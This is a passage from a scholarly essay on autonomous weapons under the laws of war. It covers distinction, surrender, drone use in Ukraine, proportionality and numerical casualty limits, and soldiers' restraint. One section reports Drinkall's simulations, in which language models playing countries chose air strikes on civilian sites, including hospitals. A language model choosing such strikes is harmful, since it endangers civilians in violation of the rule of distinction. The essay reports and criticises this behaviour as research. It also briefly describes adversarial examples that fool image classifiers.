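Machine learning has weakened this argument. Engineers never wrote a definition of a cat either, but software learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs. However, the same difficulty arises in labelling the photographs. Everyone can agree which photographs show a cat, but no one can correctly label a photograph of a man holding a rifle without knowing who he was and what he was doing. Software trained on such photographs learns what fighters tend to look like, which is a poor guide where civilians look the same.

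Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued in their chapter *Robotic Warfare* (2012) that telling combatants from civilians often means working out what people intend, which machines could not do. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report from the same year, gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would understand the scene at once, but a machine might register two armed individuals and someone running towards it.

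The law requires less than this argument assumes. Under guidance that Nils Melzer wrote for the ICRC in 2009, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if the act is designed to support one side by harming the other. This purpose is supposed to be visible in the act itself, so an attacker need not know what the person is thinking. Yet the act can be hard to identify without knowing the plan behind it. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch, and soldiers have often guessed wrong.

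Machines may eventually manage this. Current AI models can often describe a photograph of such a scene correctly, which few people expected in 2012. Doing it reliably in a second or two, through smoke, on a computer that fits in a cheap drone, is much harder. Guarini and Bello warned against optimism about robots in places where most people are civilians, at least until the technology had made much more progress. The base-rate example supports their warning.

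### The argument that distinction limits how armies use a weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher, the two lawyers who thought existing law adequate, distinguished in 2013 between whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and whether a particular attack with it is lawful. They argued that even a weapon with no ability to recognise civilians could be lawful in a tank battle in the desert or against warships far out at sea. Choosing to use it in a city might be a crime, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

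Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives the fullest recent version of this view. Wood argues that the law requires soldiers to direct each attack at a specific military objective, and has never required the weapon itself to distinguish civilians from combatants, which a rifle or a bomb cannot do. A weapon is not indiscriminate if it lets soldiers direct attacks in this way and limit its effects.

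Wood then separates two kinds of war. In a war between regular armies, much of the fighting is directed at equipment, and recognising a tank or a fighter jet is fairly simple. Mistakes will still happen. An anti-tank weapon that searches for certain sounds or vibrations may attack a bulldozer, and a radar-homing missile may strike a civilian radar station. Wood answers that commanders must know these weaknesses and keep the weapon away from places where such mistakes are too likely or too harmful.

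In a civil war or insurgency, fighters often look like everyone else. Wood accepts that a machine could hardly tell them apart while nobody is shooting, but notes that human soldiers usually cannot either. The law requires both to hold their fire until someone takes part in the fighting. A cautious weapon could therefore wait until it recognised a person aiming a gun at the troops or civilians it was protecting. It would miss lookouts and people who call in mortar fire by phone, treating them as civilians. Giving up many lawful targets to avoid false alarms makes the proposal stronger, but it also means the weapon would be of little use for hunting insurgents who are not fighting at the time.

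Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. The building holds many officers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and Wood assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can either drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices next door, or send in an armed autonomous drone. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that the attacker must use the drone, unless he has a pressing need to save it for later, because the law obliges him to choose the means that harms fewer civilians.

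Many readers will feel that the drone does something worse than the bomb, since it picks out a cleaner and shoots her. Wood replies that only people can attack anyone in the legal sense. The drone carries out a process, and the person who sent it aimed at the headquarters in both cases. (Some scholars think that even the bomb would breach distinction, because the attacker knows civilians will die. Wood rejects this, since it would let an army protect any headquarters by filling it with hostages.)

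Wood is right that the drone is the better of these two weapons, but the example does not show that the commander may use it with any threshold he likes. A soldier who shot a cleaner because he could not tell a mop from a gun would have to explain why he ignored the rule on doubt. Under the same rule, the commander should set the drone to fire only at people in uniform if he can do so and still kill the officers.

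The example also depends on a particular building, whose purpose and staff the commander knows. When a munition instead patrols a square for an hour looking for armed people, it is much less clear which specific military objective its commander has directed the attack at. Wood concedes that a weapon without limits of time and place could put large areas in grave danger, so in practice the defence of autonomous weapons applies to those that people keep within narrow limits.

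### Surrender and wounds

A machine could learn to recognise the signs of surrender, although critics often give surrender as the clearest case of something machines cannot understand. Wood points out that Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The burden is on the person surrendering to show this intention, so nobody has to guess at it. Soldiers can raise their hands, lay down their weapons or show a white flag, pilots can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags.

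This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. Wood's evidence that machines already recognise surrender is a set of reports from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, which Wood says in a note "are claimed" to have the ability. Soldiers also do not always surrender in the standard way. A man may crawl out of a trench with one arm broken and the other in the air, or wave a vest because he has no flag.

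People have surrendered to unmanned machines, but with humans watching. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an American drone, whose operators saw them on video. In 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had captured a position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that unmanned does not mean autonomous, and that people controlled the robots remotely in a similar operation in December 2024. Such cases show that a person can recognise a surrender through a camera, but not that software can do so alone.

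Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise, because they may make no signal. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker should recognise as unable to defend himself, so the duty depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. After the Second World War, an American tribunal applied the same idea to the German general Lothar Rendulic, judging his decision to devastate northern Norway by the information he had at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and see that he has dropped his rifle, while a pilot overhead cannot. Wood concludes that the law requires less of the pilot, and also of a weapon with limited sensors.

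Under this standard alone, an army would benefit from buying weapons with poor sensors. Wood adds that a weapon's limits restrict where its user may use it and do not excuse him. The Protocol also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood therefore accepts that weapons used against people need at least some ability to recognise those who are out of the fight, unless commanders restrict them to single strikes in which they cannot return to kill the wounded. A loitering munition that destroys itself on impact meets this exception, unlike an armed drone that circles back.

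### What has happened in Ukraine

Most published figures from the war in Ukraine concern whether drones hit what they are aimed at. According to The Decoder, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and found that automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight had raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones now often do what used to take eight or nine. Recognition software can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry at about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 km in ideal conditions.

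These figures come from people who use or sell the drones, and CSIS did not run controlled tests. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not measure distinction, because a person usually chose the target and the hit rate shows how often the drone reached it. Identifying infantry at 1 km is also much easier than recognising that one of the soldiers is a medic or has dropped his weapon.

The CSIS report does give one error rate, a 1.6 percent false-alarm rate for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones. This could mean that 1.6 percent of alarms are false, or that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm. If it means the second and drones are rare, most alarms could be false, as in the district with 100 combatants. Telling a drone from a tractor by its sound is also far easier than telling a combatant from a civilian.

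Accounts differ on how autonomous Ukrainian drones are. CSIS found no weapons in Ukraine that independently find, select and attack targets. But Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites analysts who say the Hornet drone can find and track targets on its own after being launched towards an area. Nick Brown of the defence analysis company Janes said the drone's software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment.

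Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the Hornet differently in an interview that Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays. He said the drone has a target lock, which lets it continue the attack if it loses contact with its operator, but that people still largely choose the targets. The two descriptions may apply to different versions or missions, but neither includes a count of mistaken strikes.

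Russia carried out the best-documented attack by an autonomous weapon on a civilian site. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times investigated the attack. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, but its software selected the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby.

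ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that Ukrainian investigators found no radio transmitter in the unusually well-preserved wreckage, so no operator could have controlled the drone in flight. They also found a small commercial Nvidia computer. Its unencrypted contents showed that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* cites Ukrainian officials as saying that Russia had also sent such drones against military recruitment centres. Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, though wreckage is harder to dispute than a statement.

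The drone's recognition software may have worked as its makers intended, although critics of autonomous weapons cite the attack as proof that machines make terrible mistakes. The software apparently identified a propane tank correctly, but the drone then missed it. A petrol station can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but an image of its tanks cannot show whether it does. If this one did not, the people who chose it and trained the drone to find such places broke the rule of distinction before the drone took off. An attack by a remotely piloted drone with the same orders would have been just as unlawful.

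Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous weapons against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that a former Ukrainian defence minister said these tests had killed no civilians. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government seems to have confirmed this.

### Deception and bad conditions

Enemies try to fool recognition software, and civilians have reasons to, too. After the July attack, residents of Zaporizhzhia hung plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones would not recognise their shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a report by the Slovenian outlet 24ur. How well the sheets work is unclear.

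Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts an informal American trial. Engineers spent six days training a sentry system to detect approaching people, and then eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, because they did not look like the walking people it had learned from.

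An autonomous weapon can breach distinction by mistaking a harmless object for a weapon, though not by missing a soldier. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made a standard image classifier label it a rifle from most angles. They knew the classifier's inner workings, which an enemy might not. Still, an army that wanted to discredit an opponent could try to make civilian vehicles look military to the opponent's drones, in ways people would not notice.

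Bad weather can cause recognition errors even when no one is trying to deceive the system. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) added simulated fog, snow, blur and similar faults to ordinary test photographs, and the accuracy of a widely used classifier fell from about 76 percent to about 39 percent. Newer software handles these conditions better, and military sensors can combine images with heat or radar. However, the measured results are for civilian software and everyday pictures, while claims that drones see through camouflage come mostly from manufacturers and the armies that buy from them. Anyone deciding whether a weapon can meet the rule of distinction needs its error rates on people, measured in the conditions where it will be used and while someone is trying to deceive it.

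### What even a perfect classifier would miss

A weapon that distinguished combatants from civilians perfectly would satisfy Walzer's account of who may be killed but not McMahan's, which depends on moral responsibility that neither soldiers nor sensors can observe. Even a defender who used such a weapon against an invasion would kill frightened conscripts who bore almost no responsibility for it.

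An army might try to fill this gap with data, such as intelligence files that can sometimes show who volunteered, gave the orders, or raised money for drones. But a system that scored people for responsibility would give high scores to some civilians, such as propagandists and weapons designers, and low scores to many soldiers. A government at war would then choose the threshold, making Lazar's dilemma a practical one. This is a good reason for revisionists to keep the law's cruder categories, as McMahan does. Uniforms and weapons are poor evidence of guilt, but people can check them, and relying on them stops the killing from spreading to anyone a government blames for the war.

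### How much human judgement distinction requires

Distinction requires people to have good grounds for expecting that a weapon will attack only what the law allows. It does not by itself require a person to look at every target before the weapon strikes. For a munition that searches for air-defence radars, planners can have those grounds before launch, as long as the search area is small enough and the time short enough for their information to stay accurate.

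Weapons that pick out individual people among civilians are a different case, because no public evidence from Ukraine shows that software can do this with the low error rates that the base-rate example requires. Until someone shows this in realistic tests, an army that wants to attack people among civilians needs a person to judge each target, though people also make mistakes when they approve a machine's choices. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would turn this caution into a fixed rule. Distinction supports the caution but not a permanent ban, because a machine might one day pass the tests.

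Whatever the tests show, people will still have to decide which kinds of object or person a weapon should search for and how certain an identification must be before the weapon strikes. They can make these decisions months before an attack and far from the front. In Zaporizhzhia, these decisions may have mattered more than anything the drone's software did during the attack.

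## Proportionality and the weighing of civilian harm

Even a weapon that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier can kill civilians who live or work near its target. The rule of proportionality allows some of these deaths, as long as they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. To apply the rule, an attacker has to estimate the harm to civilians, estimate the advantage, and judge whether the harm is excessive. Armies have a method for estimating the harm, and computers can do much of it. The dispute over autonomous weapons is mostly about the other two tasks.

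### Three tasks in one rule

The harm to civilians is a factual matter, even though nobody knows it beforehand. Analysts may predict that a certain bomb on a certain street will kill about three people. They can find out how accurate such predictions are by comparing many of them with what happened.

Military advantage is only partly a matter of fact. Engineers can estimate the chance that a strike will destroy a bridge, but how much this would help depends on the attacker's plans. A bridge that enemy tanks will cross tonight is a valuable target, but next week it may be worth nothing, or the attacker may need it. Additional Protocol I requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct", which excludes vague benefits such as a hoped-for drop in enemy morale. Lawyers still disagree about whether some other benefits count, such as the safety of the attacker's own troops.

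Judging what is excessive is harder still, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, points out that proportionality presupposes some third thing to which both can be related, which the treaty does not name. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, calls this missing element a coefficient. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, he says nobody knows by how much to multiply an attack's military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) notes that attackers can exploit this. If the target is a mid-level commander, no rule determines whether five, ten or twenty civilian deaths would be too many.

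Attackers have to judge proportionality for each attack. For this reason, the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) warns against judging legality by the ratio of civilian to combatant deaths across a whole war. An army's general record therefore cannot show that a particular strike by an autonomous weapon is proportionate, so a person or a machine has to assess each strike.

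### How armies estimate civilian deaths

The United States armed forces use a procedure called collateral damage estimation, and versions of its manual are public. Analysts confirm the target and look for civilian buildings nearby. They then draw a circle around the aim point, using a radius known from weapons tests. If any of those buildings lies inside the circle, they try a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of attack until it lies outside. If nothing works, they use tables of how densely people occupy such buildings by day and by night to estimate how many people will be inside, and from this they get an expected number of civilian deaths.

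The method leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as a passing driver. Its estimates are also only as accurate as the information about who lives where. But a computer can do almost all of the arithmetic, probably more consistently than a tired staff officer.

An autonomous munition makes civilian harm harder to estimate because its users do not know where it will strike when they launch it. They could still estimate the harm beforehand for every part of a 5 km by 5 km search area, and load the munition with a map of places it must not strike. This would be a real precaution, but the map would not account for civilians who returned home after the launch.

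Even a careful estimate of expected civilian deaths does not determine whether a strike is proportionate. It also leaves out how the risk is distributed, which may matter morally. A strike with a 30 percent chance of killing four civilians has an expected toll of 1.2 deaths, and so does a strike with a 1.2 percent chance of killing a hundred. Some commanders would accept one of these strikes and refuse the other, and the expected toll does not settle whether they are right to do so.

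### A radar in the morning and in the afternoon

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar stands beside a house. A strike on the radar would kill a family of four if they are at home, and there is a 30 percent chance that they are, so the expected toll is 1.2 deaths. This morning a helicopter is due to fly past the radar to rescue twenty wounded soldiers, and missiles guided by the radar would probably shoot it down. The commander judges that destroying the radar justifies the risk to the family.

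A commander launches a munition that can circle for eight hours and sets it to attack a radar only if the expected number of civilian deaths is below two. At noon the army cancels the flight that the radar would have threatened. At three o'clock the radar switches on and the munition detects it. An attack still has a 30 percent chance of killing a family of four, as it did in the morning. That is 1.2 expected deaths, which is below the limit, so the munition dives. But destroying the radar now gains the army very little, and if someone had asked the commander at three o'clock, he might well have said that it was not worth the risk to the family.

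The munition identified its target correctly and used the right figure for expected harm, but its harm limit was wrong because it relied on an assumption about the military advantage that morning. If *H* is the expected harm, *A* the military advantage and *k* Sulitzeanu-Kenan's missing coefficient, the strike is proportionate when *H* ≤ *kA*. A limit fixed at launch replaces *kA* with a constant, which is safe only as long as *A* does not fall.

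A commander has a duty to call off an excessive attack, so if he hears about the cancelled flight, he must recall the munition if he can reach it, but jamming may make this impossible. He could have set the limit to expire at noon. Engineers could also try to make the munition work out the military advantage itself. Because its sensors could not detect the flight schedule or the general's plans for the coming week, it would have to carry that information and receive updates, and an enemy who captured it intact could obtain the information.

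### The argument that no rule can replace judgement

Some philosophers think that better information would not remove the difficulty. Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argued that proportionality requires human judgement by its nature, because the value of a target and the weight of the lives at risk depend on the context and cannot be reduced to a calculation. He compared the decision to kill with a trial. A state could automate its courts, but in his view it owes defendants a person who considers their case, including whether the usual rule fits it. He thought that people at risk of being killed were owed at least as much.

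Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued more generally in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning no list of rules would lead someone without moral sense to the right answer in every situation. The radar example shows why this is plausible. The rule "fewer than two deaths per radar" gives the wrong answer in the afternoon. One can add an exception for cancelled flights, but it fails if the radar also protects a missile battery that is about to fire on a town. Each exception needs another, while an experienced officer can often see which facts matter without having listed them beforehand.

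Machine learning offers a reply here, as it did to Sharkey's argument about distinction. A system could pick up the pattern from thousands of past strikes, much as officers learn from cases and from each other. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had a further argument, which was that moral judgement takes abilities that robots cannot have, such as moral imagination or perceiving a fact as a moral consideration. They may be right about what judgement is. But the family beside the radar would be just as safe with a machine that lacked moral imagination and reached the same verdicts as a good officer. (Whether it matters that such a machine does not act for the right reasons is a separate question, about respect for the person killed.)

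The reply therefore answers the claim about rules. The labels are again the weak point, because someone would have to mark each past strike correctly as proportionate or excessive. Governments keep their assessments secret, partly so that enemies cannot predict their operations and partly to avoid compensation claims. An army could use its own files, but these record what its officers approved, not what they should have approved, so a system trained on them would learn the army's bad habits as well as its good ones.

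### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models seem the most likely learning systems for this work, because they can take in a description of a case that nobody has reduced to numbers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries through 14 turns of an air conflict. On each turn, the model chose up to three actions for each country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

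Ten of the possible strikes hit civilian sites or "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall gave each a casualty figure by averaging three historical cases. A bridge on a supply route counted as five expected civilian deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

All three models attacked civilian sites. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The mean casualty figure for strikes on civilian and dual-use sites was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. This figure rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

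The attacks on civilian sites are alarming, but they are failures of distinction rather than proportionality, since nobody may bomb a working hospital however great the military advantage. The casualty figures are weak evidence about proportionality, because Drinkall measured how much harm the models accepted but not what the strikes would have gained. A country that accepts more civilian deaths late in a war may have become callous, or it may be attacking more important targets. Drinkall also cautions that the figures do not account for the time of day, population density or any warnings. All three models are now several generations old, so their scores do not show how current models would behave.

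Drinkall describes a different kind of test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave language models openly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. This tests whether a model recognises a flagrant crime, but again doesn't require it to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A test of proportionality would keep the civilian harm fixed and change only the military advantage, to see whether the model's answer changed in the right direction. Researchers have already given people a similar test.

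### How well people judge

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel asked 1,483 people how many civilian deaths two attacks could justify (*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, 2019). The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The journal version is *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

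Every participant read, in random order, about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. In both descriptions, no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity. Participants who thought the target legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, only if civilian deaths stayed within a number they named, or almost regardless of how many civilians died. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

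The academics and officers understood the principle. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers and allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. About half of the public gave one of the extreme answers and about half named a number, and their answers did not vary reliably with the target. But the academics and officers who named a number disagreed widely. The table gives the median of the highest number of deaths they would allow, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

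| | Enemy headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

If a strike on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, at least a quarter of the officers who named a number would forbid it, because they set their limit at 30 or lower, and at least a quarter would allow it, because they set theirs at 200 or higher. A few officers named numbers so large that the average exceeded 11,000.

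Nationality explained some of the differences, but academic discipline and combat experience did not. American academics and officers allowed more deaths than the others and disagreed more among themselves, while Israeli officers were stricter. Statman and colleagues first asked some participants whether an attack that killed 30 civilians would be permissible, to see whether an arbitrary number would influence the limit they later set. The number influenced the academics and the public, but the team found no such effect on the officers.

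The exact figures may be unreliable because fewer than 200 people in each group named a number for either target, and the descriptions were brief. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a jurist who commented in the same report, suspected that some of the disagreement came from different guesses about how useful the attacks would be. Officers planning a real strike would know more. But Kremnitzer also thought that people have conflicting moral intuitions about killing bystanders, which a better briefing would not remove.

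Other research supports him. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* describes an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgements responded to the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist reports a warning from the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen that gut instinct and emotion can cut short deliberation about proportionality.

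These results weaken the argument that humans should stay in charge because they judge proportionality well. Asaro's defendant is owed a person who considers the case, but the judgement would depend greatly on who that person was. The results also weaken the case for handing the judgement to machines. Nobody can certify that a system judges proportionality accurately when the middle half of the academic experts' answers spans a tenfold range. A developer could train the system to agree with the median expert, but the median depends on which country the experts come from.

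The experts did agree about extreme cases. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only these in mind when they chose the word "excessive". Cohen argues in a response to the study that in all other cases, civilians get most of their protection from the steps an army takes before and after an attack: gathering intelligence, planning, giving warnings, leaving the decision to whoever knows most, and investigating afterwards. He says that no international court has convicted anyone merely because civilian harm was excessive. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the accused had also neglected precautions.

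*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person deciding instead of looking for a correct number. Since a munition has no character, investigators taking this view would ask whether the officer who launched it took the family beside the radar seriously when he decided how long the weapon could search. This is harder to measure than casualties, but they could learn a good deal from what he asked his staff before the launch.

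### Casualty limits set in advance

Armies have tried to make the judgement more uniform by setting numerical limits. The American military's "non-combatant casualty value" is the number of civilian deaths that officers expect from a strike, and commanders have compared it with a limit for the theatre of war. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the limit was reportedly 30, and a strike expected to kill that many civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008 the limit for strikes in towns was reportedly 35. Both figures come from a 2014 study by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who relied on leaked documents and testimony because the rules are usually secret. In 2016 *USA Today* reported that American commanders fighting Islamic State could accept up to ten civilian deaths in some strikes.

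Officially, these limits determined who had to approve a strike, though people sometimes describe them as the number of civilians that the United States was willing to kill for each target. An officer planning a strike below the limit still had to judge whether the harm to civilians was excessive, and killing 29 civilians to destroy a single lorry would have been a crime in Iraq, whatever the limit. But such a limit can easily become an allowance. An officer in a hurry may assume that a strike below it is permitted, because nobody above him will ask about it. Reports on Israel's use of Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets, describe limits that worked much more like allowances.

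An autonomous weapon could apply such a limit perfectly, but the limit would work differently. In Iraq in 2003, officers had to refer strikes above the limit to someone more senior. A munition out of contact cannot refer a strike to anyone, so it can only hold its fire above the limit and attack below it. Any harm below the limit is then permitted automatically, because no one makes the second judgement that an officer in Iraq was supposed to make.

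A limit is still useful if an army sets it so low that strikes below it would hardly ever be excessive. For example, planners might let a munition attack only where they have good evidence that no civilians are within range of its warhead. This rule would keep the weapon out of the cases where the experts disagreed. It would also forbid many lawful attacks, including the morning attack on the radar. An army that wants to make such attacks needs a person to judge them.

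### Judging a limited attack before it begins

A commander who knows the area, the type of target, the number of weapons and the hours of the attack could judge before launch whether the harm it might do is excessive for what it is meant to achieve. If it is not, the munition only has to stay within the limits the commander considered, and doesn't have to weigh the harm itself. On this view, a human must judge proportionality, as Asaro argues, but need not do so at the moment of the strike. Artillery officers already work this way, since they cannot call back a shell in flight.

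However, a shell lands within a minute or two, while the munition in the example circles for eight hours. The commander's judgement is reliable only while the facts behind it remain true. The locations of houses rarely change in a day, but a family's whereabouts or a mission's purpose can change within the hour.

He also has to judge the attack as a whole, not just a typical strike within it. If he sends ten munitions against ten radars, each beside a similar house, the expected toll is twelve deaths. If the risks are independent, a 30 percent chance of killing a family, which seemed tolerable for one radar, becomes a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, chance of killing at least one family across all ten. The military advantage is not simply the sum of the advantages of each strike either. Destroying nine radars may be useless if the helicopter has to pass the tenth, or destroying three may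 be enough to open a route, in which case the other seven strikes endanger families without adding any advantage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage of an attack considered as a whole. On that reading, a commander can count the open route as the benefit, but munitions that cannot communicate with one another cannot detect when they have already opened it.

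In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a United States Army colonel, accepts judgement in advance within limits. He holds the commander responsible for obeying the rules of *jus in bello*. Where communications have failed, he would allow weapons only limited autonomous responses, under strict conditions programmed beforehand by people. The radar example suggests that one of these conditions should be an expiry time, which the commander sets according to the reason for the attack, not the munition's fuel supply.

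Proportionality requires someone who knows the plan to decide what the attack is worth, and to decide again if the plan changes while the weapon is still searching. It does not require a person to approve each dive. For the rescue flight, the commander's judgement holds until the helicopter returns or someone cancels the mission. If he cannot count on being able to call off the munition at that point, he should limit its search to the period in which he is confident the flight will go ahead.

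## Restraint in soldiers and in machines

An attack can hit a lawful target and cause proportionate harm, and still be wrong because the attacker could have achieved as much with fewer deaths. The requirements of necessity and precaution rule out such attacks. How much restraint they require of a soldier has always depended partly on the danger he is in. Because a machine has no life to lose, some defenders of autonomous weapons expect machines to fight with more restraint than people, and a few think armies may have a duty to use them.

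### Due care and the soldier's own risk

Soldiers often know that an attack will kill civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, they may go ahead only if the act is permissible in itself, they intend only its good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that people next door will die can meet these conditions, but not one who bombs those people to frighten the factory's workers, even if the same number die.

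Walzer thinks the doctrine lets soldiers off too lightly, since a pilot can always say that he did not intend the deaths. He adds a requirement that soldiers try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. He takes an example from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British infantryman in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village. The safest method for the soldiers was to throw a grenade in before looking. Richards and a comrade shouted into one cellar twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer. Each shout would have warned any Germans hiding below, and Walzer thinks soldiers should take that kind of risk. He does not ask them to take risks that would almost certainly wreck the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

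Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, disputed this in 2005, arguing that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to civilians in territory it does not control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with those civilians as they would with their fellow citizens.

If a robot goes down the cellar steps instead, much of this disagreement disappears, because the side that sends it risks only money, time and the success of the mission. Suppose a drone costs $50,000, and flying low enough to see whether a house is occupied carries a 20 percent chance of being shot down. The check costs $10,000 on average, which is a small amount to spend to protect a family's lives. If a pilot on board faced the same 20 percent chance of dying, many people would excuse the pilot from checking. Due care therefore requires more of an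 army that fights with machines, because the best excuse for not checking, the danger to its own soldiers, no longer applies.

The excuse applies again when machines fight alongside people. If the robot waits at the cellar door while a platoon crosses the street outside, the delay puts the platoon at risk. A commander with only three drones left may also be very reluctant to lose one over a doubtful identification.

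### Minimal force against enemy soldiers

Double effect and due care protect civilians, but the principle of necessity may also protect enemy soldiers. Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue in *Jus in bello Necessity, The Requirement of Minimal Force, and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) that necessity requires soldiers to use no more force against each other than they need to achieve their military purpose. They say writers on autonomous weapons have overlooked this requirement, and with it the obligations combatants have to one another.

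Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this much restraint. In his 2009 guidance for the ICRC, Melzer wrote that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. W. Hays Parks, a longtime Pentagon lawyer, replied that the law lets soldiers kill enemy combatants at any time unless they are hors de combat.

A soldier's own danger is usually the best reason for not attempting a capture. Nobody expects an infantryman who meets an armed enemy in a dark corridor to find out whether the man would surrender. A robot in the same corridor could order him to drop his rifle and wait for him to comply, or it could stun him. If either would work, killing him at once uses more force than necessary. So the less a machine needs to protect itself, the weaker the case for building it to kill, which is awkward for defenders of lethal robots.

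The argument works only in some situations. The man in the corridor may be about to fire on someone else, and a captured soldier needs people to guard and feed him. A loitering munition cannot take prisoners, since it can only attack or hold off. The requirement of minimal force then mostly constrains the people who choose the weapon, because an army that buys only such munitions has given up the option of capture years before it meets the enemy.

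### Arkin's case for restraint in machines

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that machines could fight more ethically than people. His 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* condensed the argument into six reasons.

Arkin's first reason is that a robot need not protect itself, so a commander can sacrifice it, and it need not shoot first when it is unsure who is in front of it. Another is that engineers can build it without the fear, anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes. He also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. Robots working alongside soldiers could record and report abuses, and their presence might discourage soldiers from committing them.

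The remaining reason is that people under stress can misread new information to fit what they already believe, a mistake Arkin thinks robots need not make. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack.

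He is convinced that robots can come to behave more ethically than human soldiers can, though he does not claim that they will be perfect or that they can do all this yet. The problems he calls "daunting" include turning the law into something a computer can use, telling combatants from civilians, and making clear who is responsible.

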